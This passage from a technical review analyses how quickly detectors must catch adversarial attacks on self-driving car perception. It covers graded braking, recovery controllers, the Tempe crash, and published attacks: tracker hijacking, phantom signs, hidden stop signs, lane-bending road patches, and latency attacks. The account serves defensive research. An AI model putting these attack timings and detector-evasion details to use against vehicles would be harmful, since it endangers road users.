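The general rule concerns the car's slack, meaning the distance left minus the distance it needs for full braking. At a constant speed *v*, the slack shrinks by *v* metres per second. If the car brakes at *b* while the detector deliberates, and can brake at *a* in an emergency, the slack shrinks at the rate

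$$v\left(1 - \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

With *b* = 3 and *a* = 7, that is 57% of the original rate, and it keeps falling as the car slows. The table applies this to the 100 km/h case.

| Braking during deliberation | Frames before full braking must begin | Result after 1 s of deliberation | Speed lost in 1 s if there was no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 17 | impact at 45 km/h | none |
| 1 m/s² | 21 | impact at 35 km/h | 4 km/h |
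| 2.45 m/s² | 28 | impact at 11 km/h | 9 km/h |
| 3 m/s² | 33 | stops 1.5 m short | 11 km/h |
| 5 m/s² | 83 | stops 9 m short | 18 km/h |

The gentlest response helps very little, and the useful ones are strong enough for passengers to notice. Mild braking does much better. At 50 km/h, with the obstacle 40 m ahead, a car braking at 3 m/s² stops within 36 m and does not need the emergency stop.

These figures assume that light braking begins with the first attacked frame. If the detector takes a full second to decide, the car at 100 km/h must begin light braking within about three frames to stop in time, and three frames rarely supply enough evidence for suspicion. A more realistic design has two thresholds. At *D* = 1, the ordinary threshold of 18.5 catches about 40% of attacks within the 17-frame budget. The second is a suspicion threshold of 11.6, which normal driving crosses about once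 an hour, and the car brakes at 3 m/s² once the evidence reaches it. This takes 12 frames on average during an attack, extends the budget to about 22 frames, and raises the share of attacks caught in time to roughly 70%. Braking from the first attacked frame would raise that to 96%, but the car would have to brake all the time.

Widening the gap to the car in front takes longer to help. An extra second of headway gives the detector 30 more frames, but in 100 km/h traffic, a car driving 10 km/h slower than the others needs ten seconds to open that gap. This helps when a suspicion persists, such as when a camera's readings have been slightly off for the past minute, but not when an obstacle appears suddenly.

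Light braking is also a reasonable response before the detector can tell apart a hiding attack and a creation attack. A hiding attack calls for more braking than the planner has ordered, and a creation attack calls for less. If perception reports an obstacle 80 m ahead and the detector flags it as a possible phantom, the car can brake at 3 m/s² while the detector checks, and there are still 33 frames before the car must commit to an emergency stop.

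### How probable an attack has to be

Decision theory gives a simple rule for acting on a partial probability. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way, *H* the harm that a response would prevent if so, and *C* the cost of the response if there is no attack. Responding has the lower expected cost when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{H}$$

The left side is the odds of an attack. By Bayes' rule, these equal the odds before the detector saw any evidence, *o*, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Taking logarithms turns the rule into a threshold on the accumulated evidence:

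$$\text{evidence} > \ln\frac{1}{o} - \ln\frac{H}{C}$$

If the prior odds of an attack are one in ten million, and an emergency stop prevents 100 times as much harm in an attack as it causes when there is none, the threshold for the stop is 16.1 − 4.6 = 11.5. If light braking causes a hundredth as much harm as the stop and prevents half as much, its threshold is 7.6. The evidence reaches 7.6 about eight frames before it reaches 11.5 when *D* = 0.5, and about two frames before when *D* = 2.

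All of these inputs are invented, and the prior odds are the hardest to estimate. But an error in the prior odds shifts both thresholds equally, by 2.3 for each factor of ten, and leaves the difference between them unchanged. A designer can therefore work out how much sooner to brake lightly than to brake hard without knowing how common attacks are.

*H* also depends on timing. When a collision is ten seconds away, braking a second later would prevent just as much harm as braking now, so *H* is close to zero and the rule favours waiting. As the hazard gets closer, *H* rises and the threshold falls. Weighing the consequences of braking and waiting therefore leads to the same adaptive threshold as in the previous section. It has the same weakness, since the car can't calculate *H* for an obstacle it can't see. This matters less for a mild response, which does so little harm when unnecessary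 that it is justified over a wide range of guesses for *H*.

The rule applies to a single decision, but a detector makes a new decision at every frame. A response that does little harm once may do significant harm if the car repeats it often, so the designer still has to check how often the car would respond in normal driving.

### Recovery and backup controllers

Besides slowing down, a vehicle that may be under attack can switch controllers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Real-Time Attack-Recovery for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Linear Approximations*, cite a review of 32 security surveys, only 8 of which described any response to a detected attack. They report that the most popular response is to ignore the suspect sensors, estimate the missing readings and keep the original controller. They object that the original controller is not guaranteed to be safe in this situation, and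 that these methods do not account for deadlines and require an exact model of the machine.

Their alternative hands control to a separate recovery controller. After an alarm, this controller estimates the vehicle's current state and deadline from the last trusted state, using the same kind of reachability analysis as the adaptive-window detector. It then searches for a sequence of commands that brings the vehicle into a target range by the deadline while avoiding unsafe states. If the safe and target ranges have linear bounds, this is a linear programming problem, which standard software solves in milliseconds.

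The target range contains only states that the vehicle can hold steadily, so a vehicle that recovers early can stay there until the deadline. The program therefore only has to search for recoveries of one length, which keeps the search fast.

Zhang and colleagues simulated five systems under three kinds of sensor attack. In the vehicle test, false readings began at 4 s and the alarm came at 5.6 s, which left a deadline of three control steps, or 60 ms. The recovery controller met this deadline, while an earlier method that ignored deadlines missed it. The systems recovered in all 15 combinations of system and attack. The calculation took 0.7 to 11 ms, at most 55% of a control step.

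The test conditions favoured the method, though. The experimenters fixed the alarm times by hand and gave the recovery system the attack's start time. The vehicle model was accurate to within one ten-millionth per step, far better than any model of a car on a real road. The method also can't guarantee that a recovery exists, and it fails if the vehicle is already at the edge of the unsafe states when the alarm comes.

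Starting such a controller on suspicion would save time but make it harder to tell when the attack began. CUSUM estimates this as the frame at which its total last left zero, but with little evidence the estimate can easily be wrong. If it is later than the true start, the reconstruction starts from corrupted readings. A model can reconstruct the car's own speed and position and carry forward an obstacle that the car was tracking before the attack. But whatever the threshold, it can't reconstruct a stalled car that a patch has hidden from the moment it came into view.

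*Recovery from Adversarial Attacks in Cyber-physical Systems*, a 2024 survey, separates "shallow" recovery, which repairs the data, from "deep" recovery, which also changes the controller. One deep method switches from a complex controller to a simple one and keeps checking whether the complex one can safely restart. In a car, the simple controller might keep the car in its lane and slow it down using only radar.

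Some backup controllers take over without waiting for an attack to be detected. In *A Data-Driven Approach To Preserve Safety and Reference Tracking* (2024), a module checks whether each command arriving over a network is safe to carry out. An unsafe command activates an emergency controller, which stays in charge until the system reaches a safe region. This avoids the detection delay, but it too fails when an obstacle is hidden, because driving on looks safe when the road looks empty. Switching controllers also has risks. CySER's *Cyber-physical system recovery from sensor attacks* (2025), a set of seminar slides, raises the problem of keeping a system safe and stable if it switches during recovery.

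### The suppressed second in Tempe

The Uber test vehicle that killed a pedestrian in Tempe in 2018 had no graded response to uncertainty. Nobody attacked the vehicle, and its software reported no sensor failures. The NTSB's reconstruction of the vehicle's data shows how long the uncertainty lasted.

| Time before impact | Speed | Classification | Prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 44 mph | vehicle | not in the car's path |
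| 5.2 s | 45 mph | unknown object | stationary, not in the path |
| 4.2 s | 45 mph | vehicle | stationary, not in the path |
| 3.9 s | 45 mph | vehicle | moving along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 45 mph | alternates between vehicle and unknown | alternates between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 s | 45 mph | bicycle | stationary, not in the path |
| 2.5 s | 45 mph | bicycle | moving along the next lane |
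| 1.5 s | 44 mph | unknown object | partly in the path; the car plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 s | 43 mph | bicycle | fully in the path; one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 s | 41 mph | bicycle | suppression ends; alert sounds and gradual slowdown begins |
| 0.02 s | 39 mph | | the operator takes the steering wheel |

The suppression, Uber's precaution against false alarms, ruled out light braking as well as hard braking. The software didn't alert the operator when the suppression began. She was the main safeguard in an emergency, and she had been looking down until about a second before the impact. When the suppression ended, the software still didn't brake hard, because it was designed not to brake fully when doing so could only make a collision less severe. Uber later changed this, and also made the system keep an object's tracking history when the object's classification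 changes.

At 3.9 s before impact, the car was about 74 m from the point of collision. With 0.3 s of latency, braking at a steady 3 m/s² would have stopped it in 73 m. With Uber's limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would have reached that point at about 12 mph instead of 39 mph, and 1.6 s later, when the pedestrian might already have been out of its path.

This calculation relies on hindsight. At that point the system had twice revised its assessment of an object that it predicted would stay in the next lane. A car that braked at every such revision might brake on every busy street, with no way to distinguish the objects that were about to cross its path.

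### What needless braking costs

The harm from a false response depends heavily on how strong the response is. Suppose another driver follows one second behind at 100 km/h and takes 1.5 s to react. If the car in front brakes at 3 m/s² for one second and then holds its speed, the follower, braking equally hard, loses 4.5 m of a 28 m gap. If the car in front makes an emergency stop at 7 m/s², the follower hits it at a closing speed of about 38 km/h, even when braking just as hard.

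Tesla cars provide real-world evidence on needless braking. In February 2022 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars that slowed for no visible reason while cruise control or driver assistance was on. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed the case on 29 June 2026 without requiring any action. Drivers typically reported losing 10 to 20 mph at highway speed over one to three seconds. At the midpoints of those ranges, a car brakes at about 3.4 m/s² for two seconds, which is slightly harder than the light braking in the worked example and twice as long.

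NHTSA counted about 25,900 reports, or one for every 27 cars, but identified no collisions. This is encouraging for a graded response, since braking of this strength annoyed many people without any known crash. However, drivers usually ended the braking by pressing the accelerator, and a driverless car may have nobody to do that. The agency also stated that closing the case was not a finding that no defect exists. After Tesla changed its software, new reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026.

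The braking in these complaints was separate from automatic emergency braking, which has its own federal rule. eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles* requires new cars to stop for a stationary vehicle without touching it from speeds of up to 80 km/h, or up to 100 km/h if the driver also brakes. It also sets two false-activation tests at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it passes between two parked cars 4.5 m apart. In both tests, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (2.45 m/s²) to the deceleration from the driver's own braking.

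So the rule allows some mild needless braking. A car that became suspicious of the steel plate and slowed at 2.4 m/s² would pass. In the worked example, braking at that limit is slightly too weak to avoid the obstacle, and the car hits it at 11 km/h. The limit applies only in the two tests, so a designer could still have the car brake harder on suspicion elsewhere, and passing the tests is little evidence of how often a car brakes needlessly in ordinary traffic.

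Manufacturers asked for more leeway in the collision tests, such as a pass for avoiding contact in five of seven runs. NHTSA refused in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024). The manufacturers' trade association also argues that the new systems would cause more rear-end collisions, according to the trade magazine Automotive Fleet. The rule's future is uncertain. The law firm Nelson Mullins, in *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, described a court challenge as still on hold after a government status report of March 2026.

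On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed in *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* to move the main deadline for automatic emergency braking from September 2029 to September 2031. In its preliminary tests of 2025 models, the systems struggled to avoid contact at high speed and in low light. The agency is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking, which a designer of graded responses would need too. Perez (2026) reported in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* that a safety group called the proposal an unnecessary delay that endangers road users.

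### An attacker who wants the car to brake

If suspicion alone slows the car, an attacker can slow it just by triggering the detector's suspicion, without deceiving the car's perception. With a suspicion threshold of 11.6 and *D* = 2, this takes about six frames, compared with nine for a full alarm. If the car brakes at 3 m/s² while suspicion lasts, an attacker who can sustain the suspicion can stop a car travelling at 100 km/h on the motorway in about nine seconds.

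Limiting the strength and duration of the early response reduces what an attacker can gain by provoking it. Suppose the car may brake at 3 m/s² at most, for at most one second, once every 30 seconds. Each successful provocation then slows it by 11 km/h, and if it speeds up again at 1 m/s², it arrives 0.2 s later than it would have. The attacker gains little from this, particularly since anyone who can make the car perceive a phantom, perhaps for only a fraction of a second, may already be able to cause an emergency stop.

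The limit has to cover the total response time, not just the response to each alarm. In *Control Barrier Function based Attack-Recovery with Provable Guarantees* (2022), a safe controller takes over for a fixed period after every alarm, because the method doesn't estimate when an attack ends. Each new alarm starts another period, so an attacker who keeps triggering alarms can keep the safe controller running indefinitely. The paper's guarantee for repeated attacks also depends on a minimum attack-free interval between them, in which the system can return to a smaller, safer set of states, but an attacker has no reason to allow that interval.

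An attacker can exploit a strict limit by triggering the braking with a harmless decoy, waiting for the second of braking to end, and hiding a real obstacle during the 30 seconds in which the car may not brake on suspicion again. At worst, the car is then where it would have been without any graded response. It can do better by staying at 89 km/h for a while instead of speeding up. At that speed, an obstacle 80 m ahead leaves a time budget of 34 frames instead of 17, without any further braking. Five minutes at this speed would add about half a minute to the trip.

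The choice of response matters as much as its size. *Robust Recovery and Control of Cyber-physical Discrete Event Systems under Actuator Attacks* (2025) studies recovery strategies that give the attacker no further chance to interfere before the system reaches a safe state. A car that switches from its camera to GPS and a map does not meet this condition if the attacker can also fake GPS signals, and the camera attack may have been meant to cause that switch. Slowing down in a straight line gives an attacker far fewer ways to interfere, because it depends on little more than the brakes and the wheel-speed sensors.

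## How long a misperception must last to cause a crash

Published experiments include attacks that must last for dozens of frames to cause harm and attacks that need only three. Waiting for more evidence works well against the first kind but poorly against the second. How long an attack must last depends less on how well it fools the object detector in one frame than on how the rest of the vehicle handles the error. A tracker or a sign memory can filter out a brief error, or preserve it long after the attack has ended. Inertia also matters, because one wrong steering command barely changes the car's path.

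The experiments also have different end points. Some end with a wrong label or track on recorded video, and others with needless braking. Only a few continue to a collision, mostly in simulation. A misperception that lasts long enough to produce a wrong label may be far too brief to cause a crash.

### Three frames that mislead a tracker

A tracker's Kalman filter estimates each object's speed from successive boxes and uses it to predict the next box. Jia and colleagues exploit this in an attack they call tracker hijacking. The attack briefly makes the object detector replace the real box with a false one slightly to the side. The false box still overlaps the prediction, so the tracker accepts it as the same object, now moving sideways. A displacement of 30 cm between two frames looks like a speed of 9 m/s, and the filter adds part of that speed to its estimate.

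When the attack stops, the detector finds the object in its true position again, but by then the predicted box has moved too far away to match it. The old track continues in the wrong direction until the deletion rule removes it, up to 60 frames later under the recommended settings. Meanwhile, the tracker treats the real object as new and ignores it until it passes the six-frame confirmation rule.

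Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 clips of recorded driving video, hand-picked from a random sample of 100. The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average, and nearly always succeeded with three. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting. Attacks that merely hid the object for less than the 60-frame deletion period worked at most 25% of the time, succeeding when the vehicle happened to change its heading while the object was missing.

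The attacks in these tests produced a wrong track, and its effect on a moving vehicle would depend on the direction of the error. If a parked car seems to pull out into the lane, the false track can last for two seconds. A vehicle braking at 7 m/s² would slow by 50 km/h in that time, although the track may drift out of the lane sooner. If a car ahead seems to leave the lane, the vehicle has no correct track of it for about nine frames (three during the attack and six during confirmation), which is more than half of the 17-frame time budget at 100 km/h. This gap would hardly matter to a vehicle following at a steady speed and a safe distance.

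Jia and colleagues also tried much shorter settings, with two frames for confirmation and five for deletion. Hijacking still took only two or three frames, but a false track would last only a sixth of a second, enough time for hard braking to slow the car by about 4 km/h. But an attacker could then delete a real object's track by hiding the object for just five frames.

### Images shown for less than a second

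Real cars have also reacted to false objects shown very briefly. In *Attacking Tesla Model X's Autopilot Using Compromised Advertisement*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021) inserted a stop sign into half a second of an advertisement and played it on a television standing in a campus road. A Tesla on Autopilot recognised the sign and stopped in the middle of the road. The car treated the sign as real even though it was a flat image and the readings from the car's depth sensors conflicted with those from its camera.

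*Phantom of the ADAS*, a longer account of the same research, also covers a pedestrian projected onto the road and the Mobileye 630, a device that warns the driver. The Tesla slowed from 18 to 14 mph for the projected pedestrian. The Mobileye only issued false notifications about a projected road sign.

According to the security company Kaspersky's article *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"*, an image had to appear for at least about 125 ms to fool the Mobileye and 400 ms to fool the Tesla, or about 4 and 12 frames at 30 frames per second. The researchers measured the Tesla's threshold with a screen two metres in front of the car. A smaller or more distant image might have to last longer.

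None of these tests ended in a collision. A needless stop causes a crash only if a driver behind can't stop in time. The car can also keep braking after the image disappears. Stopping from 50 km/h takes two seconds even under full braking, and the advertisement showed the sign for only half a second. The attack detector therefore has a little more time than the image is visible, provided that an alarm can still cancel the stop.

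An illusion can also be brief because it works only at close range. *PHANTOM* (2025) tested images that depend on the viewer's perspective in CARLA, a driving simulator, at 20 to 50 mph. In sunny and cloudy conditions, the attack succeeded every time within 7 to 8 m. At 50 mph, a car covers 8 m in 0.36 s, or 10 full frames. The paper describes this as a point of no return, and a detector would indeed have almost no time to decide.

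But the vehicle also has almost no time to react wrongly. Suppose the illusion looks like an obstacle 8 m ahead, and the car brakes at 7 m/s² after a 0.3 s delay. A car traveling at 50 mph slows by about 1 mph before reaching the illusion, while one traveling at 20 mph nearly stops. The attack success rate in *PHANTOM* doesn't distinguish between these outcomes, so it can't be read as a crash rate.

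### Why sign memory hinders hiding and helps creation

The Tesla stopped for a sign that had been visible for half a second, and other cars can keep a sign in memory for much longer. Wang, Xie and colleagues showed a real sign to each of four parked commercial cars for one to three seconds, then removed it. They waited up to a minute before driving each car past the spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there.

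A simple formula shows how much this memory hinders hiding and helps creation. Suppose the car approaches a sign in *m* stretches, each just long enough for the system to memorise it, and an attack works in each stretch with probability *x*. If the stretches are independent, the probabilities that a hiding attack works in all of them and that a creation attack works in at least one are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = x^m, \qquad P_{\text{create}} = 1-(1-x)^m$$

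With *x* = 0.5 and *m* = 5, a hiding attack succeeds 3% of the time and a creation attack 97% of the time, even though both fool the object detector equally often.

Wang, Xie and colleagues applied a version of this formula to three published hiding attacks, using printed signs that they filmed outdoors. The attacks fooled their target detectors in 57%, 87% and 48% of frames on average. With memory included, the estimated success rates fell to 7%, 45% and 5%. A creation attack from the same research as the second hiding attack had an estimated success rate of 88%. Against detectors that these two attacks were not designed for, the estimates were 12% for hiding and 64% for creation.

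Of the 30 hiding tests on these cars, 28 failed, many probably because the attacks didn't fool the cars' detectors in the first place. Memorising signs doesn't explain the results well, because the one car without such a memory resisted all six hiding attacks on its stop sign recognition, and both successful attacks were on a car that does memorise signs.

The low test speed also gave the cars more time to detect the sign. Wang, Xie and colleagues drove at 5 mph, the limit in the car park they used, and started about 50 m from the sign. The approach takes 22 s at that speed, compared with 3.2 s at 35 mph. If memorising a sign takes one second, an attack that works in 90% of one-second stretches would hide the sign 10% of the time at 5 mph and 73% of the time at 35 mph. The tests also measured whether the sign appeared on the driver's display, so they provide little evidence of what the cars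 would have done.

### Hiding an object during the approach

Stop sign attacks can fail even when the car has no long-term memory. Wang, Luo and colleagues (*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, 2023) filmed printed signs from 45 m down to 4 m and measured how often each object detector missed the sign at each distance. They then deleted sign detections at those rates in a simulated car with a tracker, planner and controller. The most effective of five older attack-detector pairs fooled the detector in 71% of frames, but none of the five made the car run a stop sign at 25, 30 or 35 mph.

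The attacks fooled detectors at distances where this did not keep the car from stopping in time. At 30 mph, for example, the car needs about 15 m to brake. In the last 5 m before it had to start braking, one detector still found the attacked sign in 90% of frames, so the tracker registered the sign in time. Fooling the detector closer to the sign would have been too late, because the car was already braking.

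Wang, Luo and colleagues then redesigned the attacks for the distances at which the car has to decide whether to stop. The violation rate rose from zero to about 70% on average. At 35 mph, one redesigned attack fooled the detector in about 98% of frames between 35 m and 20 m from the sign, and the car ran the sign in all ten trials. At that speed, the car covers those 15 m in about a second and needs 20 m to brake. At 25 mph, the same attack never succeeded, because the slower car can wait to brake until it is about 10 m from the sign, and the detector found the sign in almost every frame between 15 m and 10 m.

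Gentle braking helps the attacker for the same reason. When the simulated car braked at 3.4 m/s², one of the older attacks caused violations in 20% of runs with the tracker settings of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, and in 50% with those of Autoware. At 6 m/s², it caused none. By the usual braking formula, the stopping distance from 35 mph is 36 m at 3.4 m/s² and 20 m at 6 m/s². A car that brakes gently therefore has to recognise the sign from farther away, when the sign is still small in the image and hiding attacks work best.

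Pedestrians were easier than stop signs to hide for long enough to cause a crash. In the same simulation, a patterned T-shirt from earlier research led to collisions in 47% of runs on average, and a redesigned version in 82%. Against the newest of the three object detectors, the original shirt caused collisions in no runs at 25 mph, 10% at 30 mph and 60% at 35 mph. The older stop sign attacks are therefore a poor guide to hiding attacks in general.

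The simulation may also underestimate the older attacks because it deleted detections at random, independently in each frame. With independent deletions, an attack that works in 60% of frames has only a 5% chance of causing six misses in a row. A real patch looks almost the same in neighbouring frames, so its successes tend to come in the long runs that an attack needs to prevent a track from forming or to delete an existing one.

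### Road patches and the limits of steering

Lane keeping has no confirmation rule to delay an attack, but it limits how fast the steering angle can change. In *Dirty Road Can Attack* (2020), Sato, Shen and colleagues studied patches that look like road repairs and bend the lane lines detected by OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system. OpenPilot allowed the steering angle to change by at most 0.25° every 10 ms. At 45 mph, an error in a single frame could therefore move the car sideways by no more than 0.3 mm before the next frame, however large the error.

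The attack therefore has to continue over many frames. Sato and colleagues digitally inserted patches into 40 recorded driving clips and calculated how the car would have moved in each clip for one attack to the left and one to the right. An attack succeeded if the car deviated by 0.735 m on a highway or 0.285 m on a local road, enough to cross the lane boundary, within 2.5 s. At least 97.5% of the attacks succeeded, in about 0.9 s on average. The success rate was 100% with patches 36 m long but fell to 66% with patches 12 m long, which affect fewer frames.

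A rough calculation shows why the time is so close to a second. Take a car with a wheelbase of 2.7 m and a steering ratio of 16, travelling at 45 mph. If the steering turns at the maximum rate, the sideways distance in metres after *t* seconds is about

$$y = 0.68\,t^3$$

The car reaches 0.285 m after 0.75 s and 0.735 m after 1.03 s. The attack is therefore about as fast as the steering limit allows, so fooling the lane detector more thoroughly would hardly speed it up.

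A detector has less time than this, because the car is already turning when the alarm comes. Halfway through that time, the car has moved only an eighth of the distance to the lane boundary, but it must reverse its steering to avoid crossing. If the same steering limit applies to the correction, the correction must begin within about 0.45 s on the highway and 0.33 s on the local road. Latency has little effect on these times because it delays both the wrong steering and the correction. At 20 frames per second, the rate implied by OpenPilot's steering limit, the detector has nine frames on the highway and six on the local road. An attack that ended after half a second might therefore still push the car over the line before it recovered. A backup controller that could steer faster would gain some time.

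Sato and colleagues also tested whether the attack caused collisions. In simulation, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in every run, from 18 starting positions. On a real road, they drove a Toyota Camry at 28 mph towards cardboard boxes just outside its lane. In this test, they fed the false lane lines from the simulation into the car's software instead of using a patch. The car hit the boxes in all ten trials with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

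The car's other safety features didn't help. The lane departure warning used the same false lane lines. The forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten trials, on average 0.46 s before impact, and automatic emergency braking never activated. *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks* (2023), which attacked adaptive cruise control, found that emergency braking and human drivers did more to prevent harm. Emergency braking is designed mainly for obstacles straight ahead, so it may work better against attacks that make the car approach the vehicle in front than against attacks that steer the car into something beside the lane.

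The more recent *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) uses a projector to put false lane lines on a test track. The lines appear five seconds into the drive and stay for eight seconds, about nine times the average time to lane departure in the patch study. The design can therefore test whether the car is vulnerable, but not how short a successful attack could be.

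### One critical step in a simulator

Reinforcement learning agents can fail after much shorter attacks. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2017) attacked agents playing five Atari video games. A strategically timed attack reduced the agents' scores as much as a constant attack but altered only a quarter as many steps.

*Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) reduced the number of altered steps further by predicting the consequences of an error a few steps ahead. Two altered steps were enough to make an agent miss the ball in the games Pong and Breakout. Simulated robots failed after one to five steps of about 4 ms each. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, one altered step usually led to a collision or a loss of control.

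The timing of an attack matters a great deal. The 2017 method had to attack about 80 of the 400 steps in a TORCS drive to do as much damage as the later method, which waited until the car was near a corner and already unstable. The 2017 method attacked when the agent most strongly preferred one action, which was often on a straight stretch of track, where the car could recover from an error.

The one-step figure probably doesn't apply to a road vehicle. The TORCS agent sets the steering angle directly, anywhere from full left to full right, while OpenPilot limits the change to 1.25° between camera frames. The agent also receives measurements such as its speed and its distance from the centre of the road instead of camera images, and a patch on a wall can't alter those. The attacker in these tests could change the inputs precisely enough to obtain a chosen wrong action. A vehicle also usually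 has some room to correct an error, unlike a Pong agent, which loses the point if it misses the ball once.

The importance of timing is more likely to carry over. In the driving examples, a car with 80 m of visibility has 17 frames to spare at 100 km/h but none at 113 km/h. An attacker who can wait for a moment with so little margin needs a much shorter attack than one whose patch has to work on every passing car.

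### Attacks that slow perception down

Latency attacks slow the perception software instead of making it detect the wrong objects. The car may still detect an obstacle correctly, but too late. *SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) does this by overloading the tracker with false objects. These stay in memory as tracks until the deletion rule removes them. The tracker compares every new box with every stored track, so each frame takes longer as false tracks accumulate.

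On recorded video, the attack raised the processing time of one common detector and tracker to 1,082 ms per frame, about 50 times normal. Ma and colleagues then added delays to Baidu Apollo's perception in a driving simulator. The car faced either a vehicle changing lanes or an intersection with a stop sign, with ten runs for each scenario and tracker. The car never crashed without an attack. The table gives the processing time on one graphics card and the crash rate averaged over the two scenarios, for SlowTrack and two older attacks that target only the object detector.

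| Tracker | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SORT | 199 ms, 15% | 411 ms, 35% | 1,082 ms, 95% |
| ByteTrack | 188 ms, 0% | 427 ms, 40% | 621 ms, 85% |
| FairMOT | 359 ms, 20% | 914 ms, 40% | 1,731 ms, 100% |
| BoT-SORT | 2,460 ms, 45% | 3,195 ms, 50% | 4,101 ms, 100% |

For each tracker, longer delays led to more crashes. This pattern doesn't hold across trackers, since the crash rate was 85% with a delay of 621 ms for one tracker but only 50% with a delay of 3,195 ms for another. The results are good evidence that slow perception can cause crashes, but they don't give a threshold in milliseconds.

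Extra latency shortens the time budget by the same amount. With the SORT tracker, the attack adds about 1.06 s, which cuts the budget of the car at 50 km/h from 1.59 s to 0.53 s, or from 47 camera frames to 15. At 100 km/h, the car can't stop in time even if it brakes on the first result. The attack detector also receives fewer results. If the tracker takes a second to process each frame, a CUSUM test that relies on its output gets about one score a second instead of 30, and may not get any during those 15 camera frames.

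However, the slowdown itself is easy to detect, because a timer on the tracker would register a 50-fold increase in computation time on the first slow frame. The timer should cover only the tracker's own computation, not the whole system's, because ordinary message delays made the whole Autoware system take more than a second in the slowest 1% of cases. Once the timer trips, the vehicle could limit the number of tracks or begin to slow down.

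The attacker has to build up the false tracks over consecutive frames and then keep renewing them. Ma and colleagues did not measure the shortest attack that would cause a crash. The slowdown could outlast the attack, though, if the tracker deletes lost objects after a fixed number of processed frames. Thirty frames normally take one second to process, but they would take 15 seconds if each frame took half a second.

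Ma and colleagues altered the video digitally and said it was unclear how well the attack would work in the physical world. *SlowPerception* (2024) projected the disturbance into real driving scenes and filmed them from a moving vehicle. Perception took 2.5 s on average, with 1,918 tracks in memory. The software processed the recordings but did not control the vehicle, so the outcome was a delay and not a crash.

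### Which attacks can be brief

The table compares the attacks for which the experiments give a usable duration. The fourth column applies the earlier CUSUM calculation. In that calculation, an attack must supply about 39 units of evidence in total for a detector with one false alarm per 1,000 hours to catch 99% of attacks before they end.

| Attack | Time needed | Frames at 30 per second | Evidence per frame for 99% detection | Outcome |
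|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker hijacking | 0.1 s | 3 | 13 | wrong track, recorded video |
| Projected sign, Mobileye | 0.125 s | about 4 | 10 | false notification, real device |
| Displayed sign, Tesla | 0.4 s | 12 | 3.3 | needless stop with a 0.5 s display, real car |
| Road patch | 0.9 s | 27 | 1.4 | lane departure, calculated from recorded drives |
| Hidden stop sign at 35 mph | about 1 s | about 29 | 1.3 | missed stop, simulation |
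| Hiding an object that already has a track | 2 s | 60 | 0.65 | deleted track, recorded video |

An attack can be brief if something in the vehicle preserves its effect. Creation attacks on remembered signs and tracker hijacking work this way and may need only a few frames. Experiments on these attacks also stop furthest from a crash. They usually end with a wrong track or needless braking, and a collision then depends on the traffic behind or on a vehicle that already has no time to spare. A single altered step is enough only for simulated agents whose errors take effect at once.

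A hiding attack must leave the car without a track of the object until the car can no longer stop in time. Success at other distances doesn't matter. In the stop sign simulation, the attack had to last about a second at 35 mph. If the car is slower or brakes harder, the attacker must keep hiding the object at closer range, where hiding is more difficult.

Road patches fall in between, because about half a second of wrong steering may be too much to correct. Latency attacks must last long enough to build up a backlog, but a timer can detect them before the backlog causes harm.

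## How many frames detectors need on driving data

Published attacks need between about 3 and 60 frames to take effect, depending on the attack and the vehicle's tracker. In published tests, detectors took anywhere from one frame to more than six seconds to raise an alarm. Some of that spread reflects real differences in detection speed, but much of it comes from researchers measuring different things. Some measured from the start of the attack, others apparently from the start of the test drive. Some gave the time a computer needs to process a frame, which can be a tiny fraction of the time the detector spends waiting for frames. Hardly any researchers tested enough normal driving to tell how many false alarms a detector would raise in an hour.

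### A braking test in worsening rain

*Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems* (Cai and Koutsoukos, 2020) measured detection delay and false alarms in the same test drives. The detector looks for camera images unlike those in its training data, whether the cause is an attack or the weather.

In the driving simulator CARLA, a car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approached a stopped car from about 100 m. Twenty times a second, a neural network estimated the distance from a camera image, and a controller used the estimates to stop the moving car 1 to 3 m short of the other. The network's training images contained only light rain, up to 20 on the simulator's scale of 0 to 100. In 92 of the 200 test runs, the rain gradually became heavier than that. In one of these runs, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 m, and the car hit the one in front.

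The detector's score comes from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then rebuilds it, and that rebuilds unfamiliar images badly. For each frame, the detector produces *N* slightly different reconstructions and measures the error of each. It converts each error into a p-value, the share of 2,040 normal images with an error at least as large. A conformal martingale then combines the *N* p-values into one number:

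$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{k=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_k^{\,\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon$$

Ten p-values spread evenly from 0.05 to 0.95, as expected from a normal image, give ln *M* = −1.2. Ten p-values of 0.05, representing an unfamiliar image, give ln *M* = 7.7. At each frame, CUSUM subtracts an allowance from ln *M* and adds the result to a running total. With an allowance of 6, one of the tested settings, the normal image would lower the total by 7.2 and the unfamiliar one would raise it by 1.7.

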